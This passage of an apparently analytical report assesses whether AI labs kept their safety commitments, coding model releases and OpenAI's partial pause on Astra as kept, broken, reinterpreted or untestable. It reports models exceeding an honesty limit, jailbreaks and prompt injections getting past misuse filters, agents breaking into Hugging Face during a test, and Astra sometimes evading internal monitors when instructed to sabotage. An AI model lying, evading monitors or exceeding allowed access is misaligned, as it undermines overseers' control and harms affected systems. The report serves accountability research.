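The industry replied that it had since replaced the old codes and added a security programme with third-party verification, according to The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002). That is a fair point about the later programme, and it fits King and Lenox's diagnosis. They contrasted Responsible Care with the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, the nuclear industry's self-regulatory body, which another scholar had judged highly successful. The institute could pass its findings to a government regulator and did so twice, and in one case the regulator ordered a shutdown.

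### Emissions targets that fell due in 2020

Corporate climate targets are a better comparison for promises with a number and a date. Jiang, Kim and Lu (2025), in *Limited accountability and awareness of corporate emissions target outcomes*, studied 1,041 firms that had set targets for 2020 and reported on them to CDP, the largest source of corporate climate disclosures. The sample includes only targets that ran for more than three years and covered most of a firm's direct emissions or its emissions from purchased energy.

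Of these firms, 633 (61%) met their targets and 88 (8%) missed them. The other 320 (31%) had targets that "disappeared", meaning the firm stopped reporting on the target before the final results were due, without having met it. Finnair, Finland's national airline, is one example. Columbia News Service's *How Companies are Shifting Climate Goalposts and Evading Accountability* (2025) reports that when 2020 arrived, Finnair's financial statements didn't mention its target for that year, and the company had set new ones for 2025 and 2045.

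The success rate depends heavily on how one counts the disappeared targets. Among firms that reported a final result, 88% succeeded. If every disappearance counts as a failure, the rate is 61%. Jiang and colleagues could check actual emissions for the firms whose disappeared targets had promised an absolute cut, and found that 63% of them would have missed. Applying that share to all 320 disappeared targets gives an overall success rate of about 72%.

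The pandemic doesn't explain much of this, since only 15% of the disappearances happened in 2020. The failed targets weren't unusually ambitious either. A likelier explanation is that firms faced few consequences for failing. The media covered only three of the 88 misses, and the researchers found no significant reaction from investors. Announcing a target, by contrast, had improved firms' environmental ratings and press coverage. All three firms whose failures made the news had admitted them in their own reports, so admitting a failure may have done a firm more harm than the failure itself.

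For every firm that openly missed its target, nearly four let the target disappear. This is probably the most useful finding for forecasting AI labs, because it suggests paying more attention to whether a clause will be removed before it applies than to whether the lab will openly break it. The parallel isn't exact, since a lab that rewrites its framework usually announces the new version, as Anthropic did in February 2026, whereas many of these firms said nothing. Some of them had also replaced an old target with a more ambitious one.

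### Which rate to start from

These figures suit different kinds of promise, and the estimates below are rough.

| Kind of AI promise | Closest evidence | Where to start |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Publish a framework or report | Seoul signatories | About 60% for all signatories, and 85% or more for the leading labs |
| Maintain a practice that outsiders can see | Wang and colleagues | About 80% for OpenAI, Anthropic and Google |
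| Maintain a practice that outsiders can't see | King and Lenox | Whatever the lab would probably do without the promise |
| Do something costly when a future condition is met | Jiang and colleagues | If the condition arises, about 60% kept, 10% broken and 30% revised or dropped beforehand |

The 85% estimate for leading labs is lower than their record of five out of five because five cases are too few to justify near-certainty. xAI never made the White House commitments and has a weaker record on the other scorecards, so a forecaster should start below 80% for its visible practices, though the studies don't show how far below.

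The third row has no percentage because the 17% for weight security mostly reflects how little companies disclosed. The Responsible Care studies suggest that a promise nobody checks should barely change the baseline forecast. The nuclear example suggests that legal duties and outside auditors could make a promise more informative.

The last row covers the if-then commitments at the centre of most frameworks, and it is the shakiest. A climate target has a fixed date, while a model may never reach a capability threshold. Frameworks have also changed every year or two, which is faster than most climate targets run, so 30% may be too low for the chance of a revision. On the other hand, far more people read the leading labs' frameworks than read an average company's emissions report. (How to adjust these starting points as evidence comes in, and how to score the result, is a question for the discussion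 of measurement.)

### Why none of these rates measures behaviour under pressure

All of the rates mix easy occasions with hard ones. Suppose a lab has 100 occasions to follow its own rules, of which 90 are easy because following the rule requires little sacrifice, and 10 are hard. If the lab follows its rules on 95% of the easy occasions and 20% of the hard ones, its overall rate is 87.5%. Using that rate to forecast a hard occasion would put the chance of compliance at 87.5% when it is actually 20%.

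None of the studies separates how companies behave under pressure from how they behave the rest of the time. Wang and colleagues recorded whether evidence of a practice existed by the end of 2024, so a lab that always red-teams its models and one that skips it when a rival is about to launch could get the same point. The Seoul deadline put some pressure on companies, but writing a document is easier than delaying a model. The AI Safety Index assesses each company broadly twice a year. King and Lenox used annual emissions data, which can't show what a plant manager did in the week when an order was late.

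The climate study comes closest to showing how firms treat their promises under pressure. Firms whose targets disappeared had been more likely to fall behind in earlier years, and targets disappeared more often in high-emitting industries, where cuts are presumably harder. In countries that required environmental disclosure, 34% of firms' targets disappeared, compared with 22% elsewhere. Jiang and colleagues suggest that firms under more pressure to succeed may see less harm in dropping a target than in missing it, but they also consider that firms elsewhere may report their successes less reliably. By contrast, firms in industries or positions that drew more press coverage of their emissions met more of their targets and dropped fewer. These are correlations between firms that differ in many other ways, and the researchers did not observe the firms' decisions. Finding out what a lab does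 when a rule becomes burdensome requires looking at individual decisions and the text in force when each was made.

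## Have labs followed their own rules when releasing models?

Between March 2025 and February 2026, outsiders objected to six releases in which Google, OpenAI or xAI appeared to do less than it had promised. Some objections were about safety reports that appeared late or never. Others were about tests, limits or safeguards that a company had tied to its model's capabilities. In five cases the company replied, in effect, that the rule didn't cover that release. In the sixth, xAI didn't reply. Over the same period, these companies also followed their rules in several releases that caused no dispute.

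### Late and missing model cards

Google and OpenAI made the oldest relevant promise in July 2023, as part of the White House commitments. *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports* (Nolan, 2025) describes it as a promise to report on all major public releases more powerful than the current state of the art. The companies didn't agree to a deadline.

Google opened Gemini 2.5 Pro to the public in late March 2025 and published a model card about three weeks later. Google said the release was experimental and that it had planned to publish the card when the model became generally available. Critics replied that people were already using the model. Google's promise has no exemption for experimental releases, so outsiders couldn't have anticipated its interpretation, and "reinterpreted" is the best code for this case. Anyone who had used the promise as a forecast would have correctly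 expected a card but been wrong about its date by about three weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-4.1 in April 2025 without a system card, and said it wouldn't write one because GPT-4.1 was not a frontier model. Critics objected that the model was a clear improvement on GPT-4o, which did have a card. The wording of OpenAI's 2023 promise supports the company's position, because it covered only models that beat the state of the art, and OpenAI was already selling a stronger reasoning model, o1. The promise probably didn't apply to GPT-4.1, so this release can't show whether OpenAI would keep it. But the developer itself judges whether a model beats the state of the art, and a company that sells several models can nearly always point to another that is stronger at something.

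xAI released Grok 4 in July 2025 without any safety report. It had never joined the White House commitments, but it had signed the Seoul commitments, which Nolan notes included transparency about a model's risk assessments and their outcomes. Dan Hendrycks, who advises xAI on safety, denied that the company had done no testing. He said it had run "dangerous capability evals", but he gave no results. Samuel Marks, a safety researcher at the rival lab Anthropic, called the missing report "reckless". xAI didn't answer Nolan's questions about whether a report existed. It published a card for Grok 4 on 20 August, about six weeks after the launch.

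xAI's own framework was of little help to anyone trying to forecast this. In the draft it published in February 2025, xAI (2025) wrote that it expected the framework to apply to "future models not currently in development". Only xAI knew whether Grok 4 was already in development by then. The company also planned to update the draft within three months and took six.

It seems fairer to code xAI's promise as "broken" than as "kept late". xAI released the model to the public without any account of its risks, and it offered no interpretation of the commitment that would allow this. A lenient coder could still choose "kept late" because the Seoul text sets no deadline for reports on individual models.

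Google and OpenAI normally published cards, so their past behaviour and their promises supported the same prediction. xAI had made the Seoul commitments, but according to Nolan, it hadn't disclosed safety testing for earlier versions of Grok. It released Grok 4 without a report, so its past behaviour was a better guide than its commitments.

### Google's Deep Think upgrade

On 12 February 2026 Google announced "a major upgrade" to Deep Think, a mode in which its Gemini models reason at length about hard problems. The announcement, *Gemini 3 Deep Think*, offered the upgrade to subscribers to Google's AI Ultra plan.

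In *AI companies are testing the limits of their own safety commitments*, Gallagher compared the release with Google's framework. She was writing for The Midas Project, the watchdog that had also graded the Seoul signatories. The framework commits Google to running evaluations when an update brings "meaningful new capabilities or a material increase in performance". The upgraded mode scored 84.6% on ARC-AGI-2, a test of abstract reasoning, while Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1%. That is almost certainly a material increase.

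When The Midas Project asked whether Google had published new risk evaluations, a Google spokesperson replied that Deep Think ran on the older Gemini 3 Pro and that the evaluations of that model applied. In a follow-up, the spokesperson said that Google had carried out "additional safety evaluations" and that these confirmed the launch was safe. Google didn't publish them at the time.

A week later Google released Gemini 3.1 Pro. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3.1 Pro Model Card* (2026), which the company's index of *Model cards* dates to 19 February, reported a full evaluation under the company's framework, "focusing on Deep Think mode". Gallagher inferred that the upgraded Deep Think had already been running on the new model, and that users had therefore spent seven days with an unannounced frontier model while Google cited tests of its predecessor. Swagath's *Google launches Gemini 3.1 Pro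 AI model across major platforms* (2026) also described the Deep Think upgrade as the new model's technical foundation.

The spokesperson's first reply may have been true in a loose sense, because Google wrote in the card that Gemini 3.1 Pro "is based on Gemini 3 Pro". But the clause depends on how much performance has improved, whatever the underlying model is called.

Judging by the evaluation, the early users of Deep Think were probably not exposed to a model that needed stronger safeguards. Google DeepMind sets alert thresholds below its capability thresholds, so that if a model stays under an alert threshold, its successors shouldn't cross the capability threshold before the next round of tests. Gemini 3.1 Pro stayed under the alert thresholds in four of five areas. In cybersecurity it passed the alert threshold, as Gemini 3 Pro already had, but not the capability threshold.

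Still, some scores had changed a good deal. The average on a set of machine learning research tasks rose from 1.04 to 1.27, where 1 is a human reference score. The model also almost always solved three tests of situational awareness that no earlier model had solved consistently. Google couldn't have known all this from the evaluations of Gemini 3 Pro.

A full evaluation probably takes more than a week, so Google may well have had most of these results by 12 February. That would fit the spokesperson's second reply and mean that Google kept its promise to evaluate but published late. Outsiders can't tell whether this happened, so they can't test the evaluation clause in this case. Outsiders had some reason to expect a model card promptly, because Google had published a separate one for the earlier Gemini 2.5 Deep Think in August 2025.

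### xAI's limit on dishonesty

xAI's limit on MASK, the honesty test, is a much simpler case because it is a number. xAI (2025) published the 50% limit in its finished framework on 20 August 2025, and these are the scores of the models it released around then and afterwards.

| Model | Date of the card | Dishonesty on MASK |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Grok 4 | 20 August 2025 | 43% |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | 26 August 2025 | 71.9% |
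| Grok 4 Fast, with reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 47% |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | 19 September 2025 | 63% |
| Grok 4.1 Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 49% |
| Grok 4.1 Non-Thinking | 17 November 2025 | 46% |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | 7 April 2026 | 27%, on a modified version |

Six days after xAI published the limit, its coding model Grok Code Fast 1 exceeded it by more than 20 percentage points. xAI's *Grok Code Fast 1 Model Card* (2025) reported the score but didn't mention the limit. The company wrote that the results "do not currently pose serious concerns" because it intended the model for coding and didn't expect people to use it widely as a general assistant. It also suggested that safety training may have made the model more willing to lie on request, because the training taught it to answer every query that didn't show clear intent to do something prohibited.

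The explanation is weak, partly because xAI acknowledged elsewhere in the same card that the model "can be used as a general-purpose chat model", and gave this as the reason for running most of the Grok 4 evaluations on it. Gallagher adds that loss of control is arguably a greater risk with a model that acts on its own, as coding agents do, than with a chatbot. Zach Stein-Perlman, the head of AI Lab Watch, told The Information that xAI was "violating the safety policy, and trying to do so quietly".

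xAI could have made a better defence than the one it gave. A coding model might fall under the framework's exception for releases whose benefits outweigh a benchmark's risks. But xAI's example there was a model that is dangerous in cyberattacks and goes only to trusted parties who defend against them, whereas it released Grok Code Fast 1 through partners and its public developer platform. It also didn't weigh any benefits against the score in the card. The right code is "broken".

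The model must have been nearly finished when xAI published the limit. If the company thought coding models should be exempt, it could easily have said so on 20 August. It's possible that the people who wrote the framework hardly spoke to the people who prepared the release. That would be useful for a forecaster to know, but it is hard to find out.

In the earlier example, a careful reader put the chance of such a release at 25% with the limit and 90% without it. For this release, the 25% forecast has a Brier score of 0.56 and the 90% forecast has a score of 0.01 (lower is better). Reading the framework would have made the forecast much worse, though one release is a tiny sample.

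But xAI soon did it again, and this time it drew less attention. Grok 4 Fast, from September 2025, is a cheaper general-purpose model that can skip reasoning to answer faster, according to xAI's *Grok 4 Fast Model Card* (2025). Microsoft's catalogue entry *Grok 4 Fast Reasoning* gives its dishonesty rate as 47% with reasoning and 63% without, so xAI broke this clause too for the mode without reasoning. The excuse about coding doesn't apply to a general-purpose model. xAI might say that the limit covers only a model's main mode, but it reported a score for each mode of Grok 4.1.

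Both modes of Grok 4.1 then passed, one of them with a dishonesty rate of 49%, a single point under the limit. Gallagher calls this figure an honesty rate, but xAI's *Grok 4.1 Model Card* (2025) reports it as the rate of dishonesty. With 1,000 questions, the margin of error is about 3 points either way, so the result doesn't show that the model's underlying rate is below 50%. The clause is still coded as "kept" because xAI promised a measured score below 50%, and the model achieved it.

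The near miss could mean that xAI trained the model until it got under the limit. A measure without a limit gives this some support. The rate at which the model gave in to a user's wrong suggestion rose from 7% in Grok 4 to 19% and 23% in the two modes of Grok 4.1, while dishonesty rose only from 43% to 49% and 46%. The scores could also have landed there by chance, because xAI had set the limit a little above its flagship's existing score, and similar models would tend to score close to it.

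The same card gives results relevant to xAI's other numerical limit, under which a system must answer fewer than 1 in 20 restricted questions about biology and chemistry. xAI's filter missed 3% of the biology questions and none of the chemistry ones. When the testers added a prompt injection, meaning text designed to trick the system, the filter missed 20% and 12%. The model may still refuse questions that the filter misses, so it may have answered fewer than these figures suggest. Grok 4.1 clearly met the limit on questions without prompt injections but may have exceeded it on questions with them, and xAI hadn't specified whether the limit applied to both.

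Grok 4.20 scored 27% on MASK, well within the limit. But xAI's *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) gives no score for the multi-agent version, which xAI also released. The company explained that the test's instructions interfere with those of the separate agents. Outsiders therefore could not tell whether that version met xAI's own condition for deployment.

Less than three months later, xAI removed the number from its rules for accepting risk. In the framework that took effect on 30 June 2026, xAI bases the final decision on "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". xAI doesn't seem to have made the change to avoid a failing score, since the latest published score was the best so far. The clause containing the number, which was the most checkable in any of the four labs' frameworks, lasted ten months.

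### GPT-5.3-Codex and an "ambiguous" clause

OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a coding model, on 5 February 2026. It was the first model the company treated as High in cybersecurity. That rating calls for safeguards against misuse by customers and against the model's own misbehaviour in large-scale internal use.

The rating itself was cautious, since OpenAI had evidence it could have cited as a reason not to apply it. OpenAI tests whether a model can find and exploit flaws, carry out an attack from start to finish, and do both consistently. The *GPT-5.3-Codex System Card* (2026) reports that earlier models had always fallen short on at least one of these three tests. GPT-5.3-Codex passed all three, although it scored only slightly higher than its predecessor on the consistency test (90% compared with 87%). OpenAI wrote that it had no "definitive evidence" of High capability but couldn't rule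 it out. The security company Irregular tested the model on more realistic attacks, and its *Model Evaluation* reports that the model completed none of them from start to finish.

OpenAI then put in place the safeguards against misuse. It trained the model to refuse clearly harmful requests and had a second model monitor conversations. People who often used the riskiest functions had to verify their identity to keep access to them.

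The dispute concerned the safeguards against the model's own misbehaviour. OpenAI added a note to the card saying it had "recently realized" that the wording of its framework was ambiguous and could suggest that a High rating in cybersecurity was enough to require these safeguards for internal use. OpenAI wrote that it had meant they were necessary only when High cyber capability came together with long-range autonomy, the ability to pursue a goal for a long time without help. It promised to make this explicit in future versions.

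Gallagher reports that the commentator Zvi Mowshowitz and Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, both concluded that the wording wasn't ambiguous. OpenAI more or less concedes the point that matters to a forecaster, because it accepts that readers could have taken the text to mean what the critics say it means. Nobody outside the company could have counted on the extra condition. This is a clear case of "reinterpreted". (The dispute also has a legal side, under California's SB 53, which belongs with the role of governments.)

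OpenAI's reading has some merit. A model that can break into systems but loses track of what it is doing after an hour is unlikely to sabotage a research programme. OpenAI had also monitored its internal coding agents for five months and took the results as a sign that GPT-5.3-Codex had a low tendency to misbehave. Outsiders know about the issue only because OpenAI disclosed it.

But OpenAI also wrote that it had no robust way to test for long-range autonomy and had to rely on substitutes, which means it had made the safeguards conditional on an ability it couldn't measure well. It acknowledged that its monitoring, which reviewed the model's actions after the fact, wouldn't have been adequate if the framework had required a formal safeguards report for internal use. OpenAI's reading of the framework therefore let it use the model widely in-house without first building the new safeguards that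 the plain reading would have required.

If OpenAI had noticed the ambiguity in January and published a corrected framework, the code would have been "revised before it was tested", but the company's conduct would have been the same. Since the two outcomes can differ by only a few weeks' paperwork, a forecaster who wants to predict what a lab will do, rather than judge whether it deserves blame, may do better to count them together.

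### Releases that followed the rules

Releases that follow a lab's rules rarely attract articles, so these cases don't show that labs ignore their rules at every release.

OpenAI's handling of biological risk is the best example of a lab following its own rules. It treats its GPT-5 models as High in biology and chemistry. The *GPT-5-Codex system card* records that OpenAI gave that model the same safeguards as GPT-5, even though few people would use a coding model to plan an experiment. OpenAI could have argued that a coding model was a special case, as xAI had just done about honesty. It applied the safeguards again to *GPT-5.1-Codex-Max* and GPT-5.3-Codex, and in March 2026 it extended its cyber safeguards to a general-purpose model, *GPT-5.4 Thinking*.

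Google's release of Gemini 3 Pro in November 2025 was also orderly. The company dated the model card 18 November, the day of the launch. That month it also published a separate document, Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), on how the model did under the framework.

| Release | What the lab had promised | Outcome |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | A report on major new models | Reinterpreted |
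| GPT-4.1 | A report on models that beat the state of the art | Untestable |
| Grok 4 | Openness about risk assessments | Broken |
| Grok Code Fast 1 | Dishonesty below 50% | Broken |
| GPT-5-Codex | Misuse safeguards for High biology | Kept |
| Grok 4 Fast, without reasoning | Dishonesty below 50% | Broken |
| Grok 4.1 | Dishonesty below 50% | Kept, narrowly |
| Gemini 3 Pro | A report on major new models | Kept |
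| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misuse safeguards for High cybersecurity | Kept |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | Misbehaviour safeguards for High cybersecurity | Reinterpreted |
| Deep Think upgrade | Evaluations after a material improvement | Untestable |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | Evaluations after a material improvement | Kept |
| Grok 4.20, single agent | Dishonesty below 50% | Kept |
| Grok 4.20, multi-agent | Dishonesty below 50% | Untestable |
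| GPT-5.4 Thinking | Misuse safeguards for High cybersecurity | Kept |

Seven of the fifteen are "kept", but that share means very little, because watchdogs and journalists found the disputed cases and anyone could raise the share to 90% by adding every minor model that came out with a card on time. A "kept" promise can also involve a lot of judgement by the lab. Before the launch of GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI hired testers to attack its misuse monitor. They spent 1,375 hours looking for universal jailbreaks (tricks that get harmful answers to many different requests) and found six that worked completely and 14 that worked partly. The UK's AI Security Institute developed one in about ten hours. OpenAI decided that these didn't block the release, since it had other layers of defence, and that the remaining risk was "sufficiently minimized", the standard in its framework. The table records only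 that OpenAI had the safeguards it promised, not whether they were good enough.

None of the disputed releases came from Anthropic. The main complaints about the company concern how it has rewritten its rules, and a release can't break a clause that the company has already removed.

### Who decides whether a rule applies

These disputes were mostly about whether a rule covered the release, not whether the lab should follow its rules. Google had to decide whether an experimental launch counted as a launch under its rules, and whether Deep Think had changed enough to need new tests. OpenAI had to decide whether GPT-4.1 was at the frontier, and whether a High rating was enough by itself to require safeguards against misbehaviour. xAI had to decide how much an honesty score mattered in a coding model. Each time, the company that wanted to release the model made the decision, and it decided in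 favour of release. Gallagher points out that no independent body exists to settle such questions before a model is released.

Some of this is a selection effect. When a rule plainly covers a release and the lab complies, there is nothing to argue about, so a collection of disputes will be full of arguments over scope even if the labs are honest. It's also normal for companies not to foresee every situation when they write rules, and they wrote these in a hurry, before they knew they would be selling coding agents, reasoning modes and teams of models that work together.

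Even so, if OpenAI and Google were simply unsure what their own texts meant, one would expect them sometimes to decide that a doubtful rule did apply, and to delay a launch because of it. The only decision like that among these releases was OpenAI's choice to treat GPT-5.3-Codex as High without being certain. That choice didn't delay the model, because OpenAI had the misuse safeguards ready, including a cyber monitor modelled on the one it built for biology in 2025. It lacked the safeguards against misbehaviour, but decided it didn't need them.

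This suggests that forecasters should ask whether a lab already has what its rules require, which is a more useful question than whether the rules require it. OpenAI had its biology safeguards running before GPT-5-Codex, and Google had finished the Gemini 3 Pro evaluation by launch day or close to it. Both labs followed their rules in these cases. xAI would have needed more training to bring Grok Code Fast 1 from 71.9% to under 50%, and it didn't follow its rule. Deep Think is a less clear case because Google may have had the results but not the report.

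The earlier starting estimate was about a 60% chance that a lab keeps a demanding conditional promise. That should rise to 90% or more if the safeguard is ready. It should fall far below 60% if the safeguard isn't ready, a launch is close, and the wording leaves any doubt about the promise's scope. It's hard to say how far below, because the list of cases leaves out models that labs held back. It's also easy to find a rule that fits a dozen cases after the fact, so this one would have to predict some new cases before it deserved much trust.

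The same reasoning applies earlier, when the lab decides what a model can do. Holden Karnofsky has described strong pressure at Anthropic to find that its models lacked the capabilities that would trigger the rules, though he doesn't think the company gave in to it. A lab has less reason to resist a rating that triggers the rules if it can interpret narrowly what the rules then require. OpenAI might have been slower to rate GPT-5.3-Codex High if that had meant keeping the model from its own engineers until a new monitoring system was ready. Nobody outside OpenAI can check this, but the cautious rating and the lenient reading of the rules may be related.

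Most of the evidence came from the companies' own disclosures. xAI published the 71.9% figure, and OpenAI published its note about the framework. Watchdogs would have had much less evidence about a company that withheld its scores, as xAI did with Grok 4 for six weeks. If critics punish only the breaches that labs disclose, labs have a reason to disclose less.

### What model cards can predict

Model cards provide most of the facts about these releases, but labs usually publish a card only when they release the model. The card can't help outsiders predict that release, because the lab has already made its decision by then.

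This also makes it hard to tell from the cards whether a rule affects what a lab releases. Suppose one lab tests ten models against a limit, releases the seven that pass and shelves the other three. A second lab builds seven models that all pass, but would have released them even if they had failed. Both labs publish seven cards with passing scores, so a reader can't tell which one enforces its limit. A failing score on a released model is much more informative. The Grok Code Fast 1 card, for example, showed that xAI had released the model despite a failing score.

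Model cards can also be wrong when they are published. The refusal scores in xAI's previous cards came only from English prompts, although the test was supposed to cover several languages, and readers had no way to know this until xAI disclosed it in the Grok 4.1 card.

A card is more useful for predicting what happens to later models. In the November 2025 card for GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, OpenAI judged the model to be below High in cybersecurity but expected models to cross that threshold "in the near future". Someone who read this alongside the Preparedness Framework could have predicted that a coming OpenAI model would have restrictions on cyber work. OpenAI's *GPT-5.2-Codex* reports that the next coding model was also below High. OpenAI then introduced the restrictions with GPT-5.3-Codex, less than three months after the forecast.

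That is a success for the documents, because commercial interest alone would give little reason to expect a company to ask some of its paying customers for identification. But the prediction was imprecise. "The near future" could have meant a month or a year, and a reader could not have learned from either text what form the restrictions would take, or that OpenAI would apply the rules on misuse but not those on misbehaviour.

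Google's alert thresholds work in a similar way. After Gemini 3 Pro passed the alert threshold for cybersecurity, readers could expect closer testing of the next model, and Google DeepMind did run additional cyber tests on Gemini 3.1 Pro for that reason. The new model's cyber abilities had increased again, so readers had reason to expect a later Gemini to reach the capability threshold itself.

Forecasts of this kind indicate that stricter treatment is coming. They can't show whether a lab would ever withhold a finished model from the public because of its own rules. Decisions about that, such as OpenAI's handling of Astra in the late summer of 2026, produce few cards.

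## When labs held a model back, had their policy called for it?

Between May 2025 and September 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic made several costly and public decisions to hold a model back or slow work on it. Their frameworks clearly required only one of these, Anthropic's decision to release Claude Opus 4 with stronger safeguards. When OpenAI partly paused work on Astra, its framework called for a stricter measure. OpenAI also cancelled Astra's successor, and Anthropic restricted Claude Mythos Preview, though no clause clearly required either decision. A forecaster who relied on the frameworks would have expected more restraint than OpenAI showed with Astra, and less than the two companies showed with Astra's successor and Claude Mythos Preview.

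### OpenAI's pause in work on Astra

If a model reaches the Critical level in cybersecurity, OpenAI's rule is to "halt further development" until the company has "specified safeguards and security controls standards that would meet a Critical standard". OpenAI published this rule in April 2025 and first had reason to apply it in August 2026.

| Date in 2026 | What OpenAI did |
| --- | --- |
| July | Began a two-week pause in some training after the Hugging Face break-in |
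| 7 August | Announced that it couldn't rule out Critical capability in Astra, and paused work that fell short of new security controls |
| 18 August | Reported that its largest planned training run and many Astra workloads were still on hold |
| 28 August | Restarted a large training run |
| 1 September | Confirmed that Astra was Critical, and judged its safeguards good enough for release |
| 3 September | Released GPT-6 Astra with its strongest cyber functions limited |

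OpenAI began slowing down before it had reached any conclusion about Astra's threshold. In July, agents running on other OpenAI models broke into Hugging Face during an internal test. Later that month, OpenAI stopped reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards for successful attempts, on the latest models it meant to deploy (Condon, 2026, *OpenAI pauses training of latest models after agents probed US government sites*). In the first week of August, a member of OpenAI's technical staff told a security conference that the company was "consciously slowing down research to enhance security", according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities*.

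The finding about Astra came a day or two later. In *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), dated 7 August, OpenAI wrote that it had concluded the night before that it "cannot rule out" Critical capability. It paused any internal activity with Astra that didn't yet meet stricter controls, such as isolated test environments and restricted network access, and continued work that did. Eleven days later, OpenAI reported that some of Astra's training and evaluation had met the new standard but "a significant number" of workloads had not.

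In a post on 1 September, OpenAI confirmed the Critical rating and said Astra's safeguards were sufficient for release. It also said it had restarted a large reinforcement learning run four days earlier. It was still holding back some smaller experimental runs.

The rating took some judgement. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes how its experts had the model attack a widely used browser and an operating system without suggesting how. Astra broke into the browser after 29 hours. The experts then found that this build lacked some of the usual protections, so they asked Astra to adapt its attack to the official release, which took another 12 hours. It defeated the operating system within 12 hours. But the security company Irregular, which ran its own tests, saw no successful attack on a fully hardened target. One of the two ways to meet the threshold requires exploits in "many"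 hardened critical systems, and OpenAI could have disputed both whether there were enough systems and whether they were hardened. It chose the stricter rating, as it had with GPT-5.3-Codex.

### Did a partial pause meet a rule about halting?

OpenAI's best defence is that the rule didn't yet apply. On 7 August the company had only failed to rule out Critical capability, and by the time it confirmed the rating on 1 September, it had built the safeguards. On this reading, OpenAI never had a Critical model without adequate safeguards, so it never had to halt.

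OpenAI's decision in February weakens this defence. It treated GPT-5.3-Codex as High in cybersecurity because it couldn't rule that level out. If it had used the same standard of evidence in August, Astra would have counted as Critical from the 7th, so a reader who knew about the February case had good reason to expect a halt.

A second defence relies on the policy's literal wording, under which the halt lasts only until OpenAI has "specified" its safeguards. The company listed new controls in its 7 August announcement, so it could have claimed that the halt began and ended that day. Instead, it kept each piece of work on hold until the work met the controls, which is stricter than the wording requires.

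Some of the work that continued was also necessary. A lab has to run a model to find out whether it is Critical or to test the safeguards around it, and OpenAI moved its safety and alignment work to the secure systems first. Hardly anyone would read "halt further development" as a ban on safety testing. But the phrase could more easily cover further training, and OpenAI continued some of that too.

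Journalists mostly described the pause as compliance with OpenAI's framework. Axios reported that the framework required the slowdown, and Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI is slowing down its next model over 'critical' cyber risk*, wrote that the steps followed the framework's rules. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks*, wrote that the framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development at the Critical threshold. Forlini's summary of the rule is fair, but OpenAI's pause was narrower than the rule's wording.

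The halting clause is best coded as "reinterpreted", because outsiders couldn't have counted on a pause that OpenAI applied to one workload at a time, though a lenient coder could defend "kept". OpenAI seems to have followed a separate clause, which requires additional safeguards during development for models that have reached "or are forecasted to reach" the Critical level. That clause plainly covered Astra from 7 August.

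### What a reader would have predicted

The rule was a good guide to the direction of OpenAI's behaviour, since the company slowed down despite strong reasons not to. When it launched Astra, it presented the model as better than Anthropic's most advanced ones, according to Semafor's *OpenAI begins phased rollout of GPT-6 Astra model* (2026), so the delay had kept it from selling its best product. OpenAI wrote that the security work had brought "great cost and delays to frontier research". Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) suggested that this may have been the first time a leading lab publicly slowed a model because of its cyber abilities, so past behaviour would have given little reason to expect it.

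On extent, the rule was a poor guide. Someone who took it literally would have expected all of Astra's development to stop.

The policy gave almost no help in predicting how long the pause would last. OpenAI restarted the large run 21 days after the first announcement, and the release came 27 days after the announcement. A reader might reasonably have expected OpenAI to need months to write a security standard for Critical models and build what it required. The work OpenAI had begun in July after the break-in probably shortened the wait.

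Two hypothetical forecasts from early August show how these errors add up. Both forecasters know about the break-in and have heard that Astra may be Critical, but only one has read the framework. The numbers are guesses.

| Forecast | Without the framework | With the framework | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| OpenAI pauses some work on Astra | 50% | 85% | Happened |
| OpenAI stops all development of Astra | 5% | 50% | Didn't happen |
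| Average Brier score (lower is better) | 0.13 | 0.14 | |

The framework improves one forecast a lot and worsens the other by about as much. It was useful to a reader sceptical enough to notice how much the rule left for OpenAI to decide. Such a reader might have put the chance of a full stop at 20% and ended up with an average of 0.03.

OpenAI wrongly predicted in the framework that it would update the document before any model reached the Critical level. On 18 August, when Astra may already have reached that level, OpenAI was still promising to revise the document, and two weeks later it rated Astra using the 2025 definition.

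### How OpenAI released Astra

OpenAI's framework allows the release of a Critical model only if safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, and the company's leadership decides whether they do. OpenAI reports that leadership made this decision after a recommendation from the Safety Advisory Group, as the framework provides.

OpenAI then released the model in stages. A limited set of organisations got it first, and paying ChatGPT customers and outside developers were to follow within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). It reserved the most advanced cyber functions for a small group of testers and planned to widen access through Daybreak Blue, a programme for defenders.

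This limit removed much of what made the model dangerous. In OpenAI's tests, the ordinary version completed 2.4% of requests to build a working demonstration of an attack, and the Daybreak Blue version completed 92%. The framework did not require OpenAI to divide access this way, but it lists restricting a model to trusted users as one possible safeguard. OpenAI had also done something similar with GPT-5.3-Codex. A reader of both documents could have predicted the form of the release fairly well, and much better than the form of the pause.

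It is harder to judge whether the safeguards were good enough. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), published on launch day, acknowledges that Astra is harder to monitor than its predecessor. When testers instructed it to commit certain acts of sabotage, it could sometimes evade the company's internal monitors. The framework requires the case for a High or Critical model's safeguards to hold up against any such ability that testers discover. OpenAI could reply that Astra did this only on instruction and was less likely than its predecessor to violate restrictions overall. But the full safeguards report is internal, and OpenAI's launch posts describe the safeguards it built for Astra but don't set a general standard for Critical models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much assurance is enough for a Critical model, which is the same complaint that *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*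 makes about High models. This makes the clause untestable.

### The cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra

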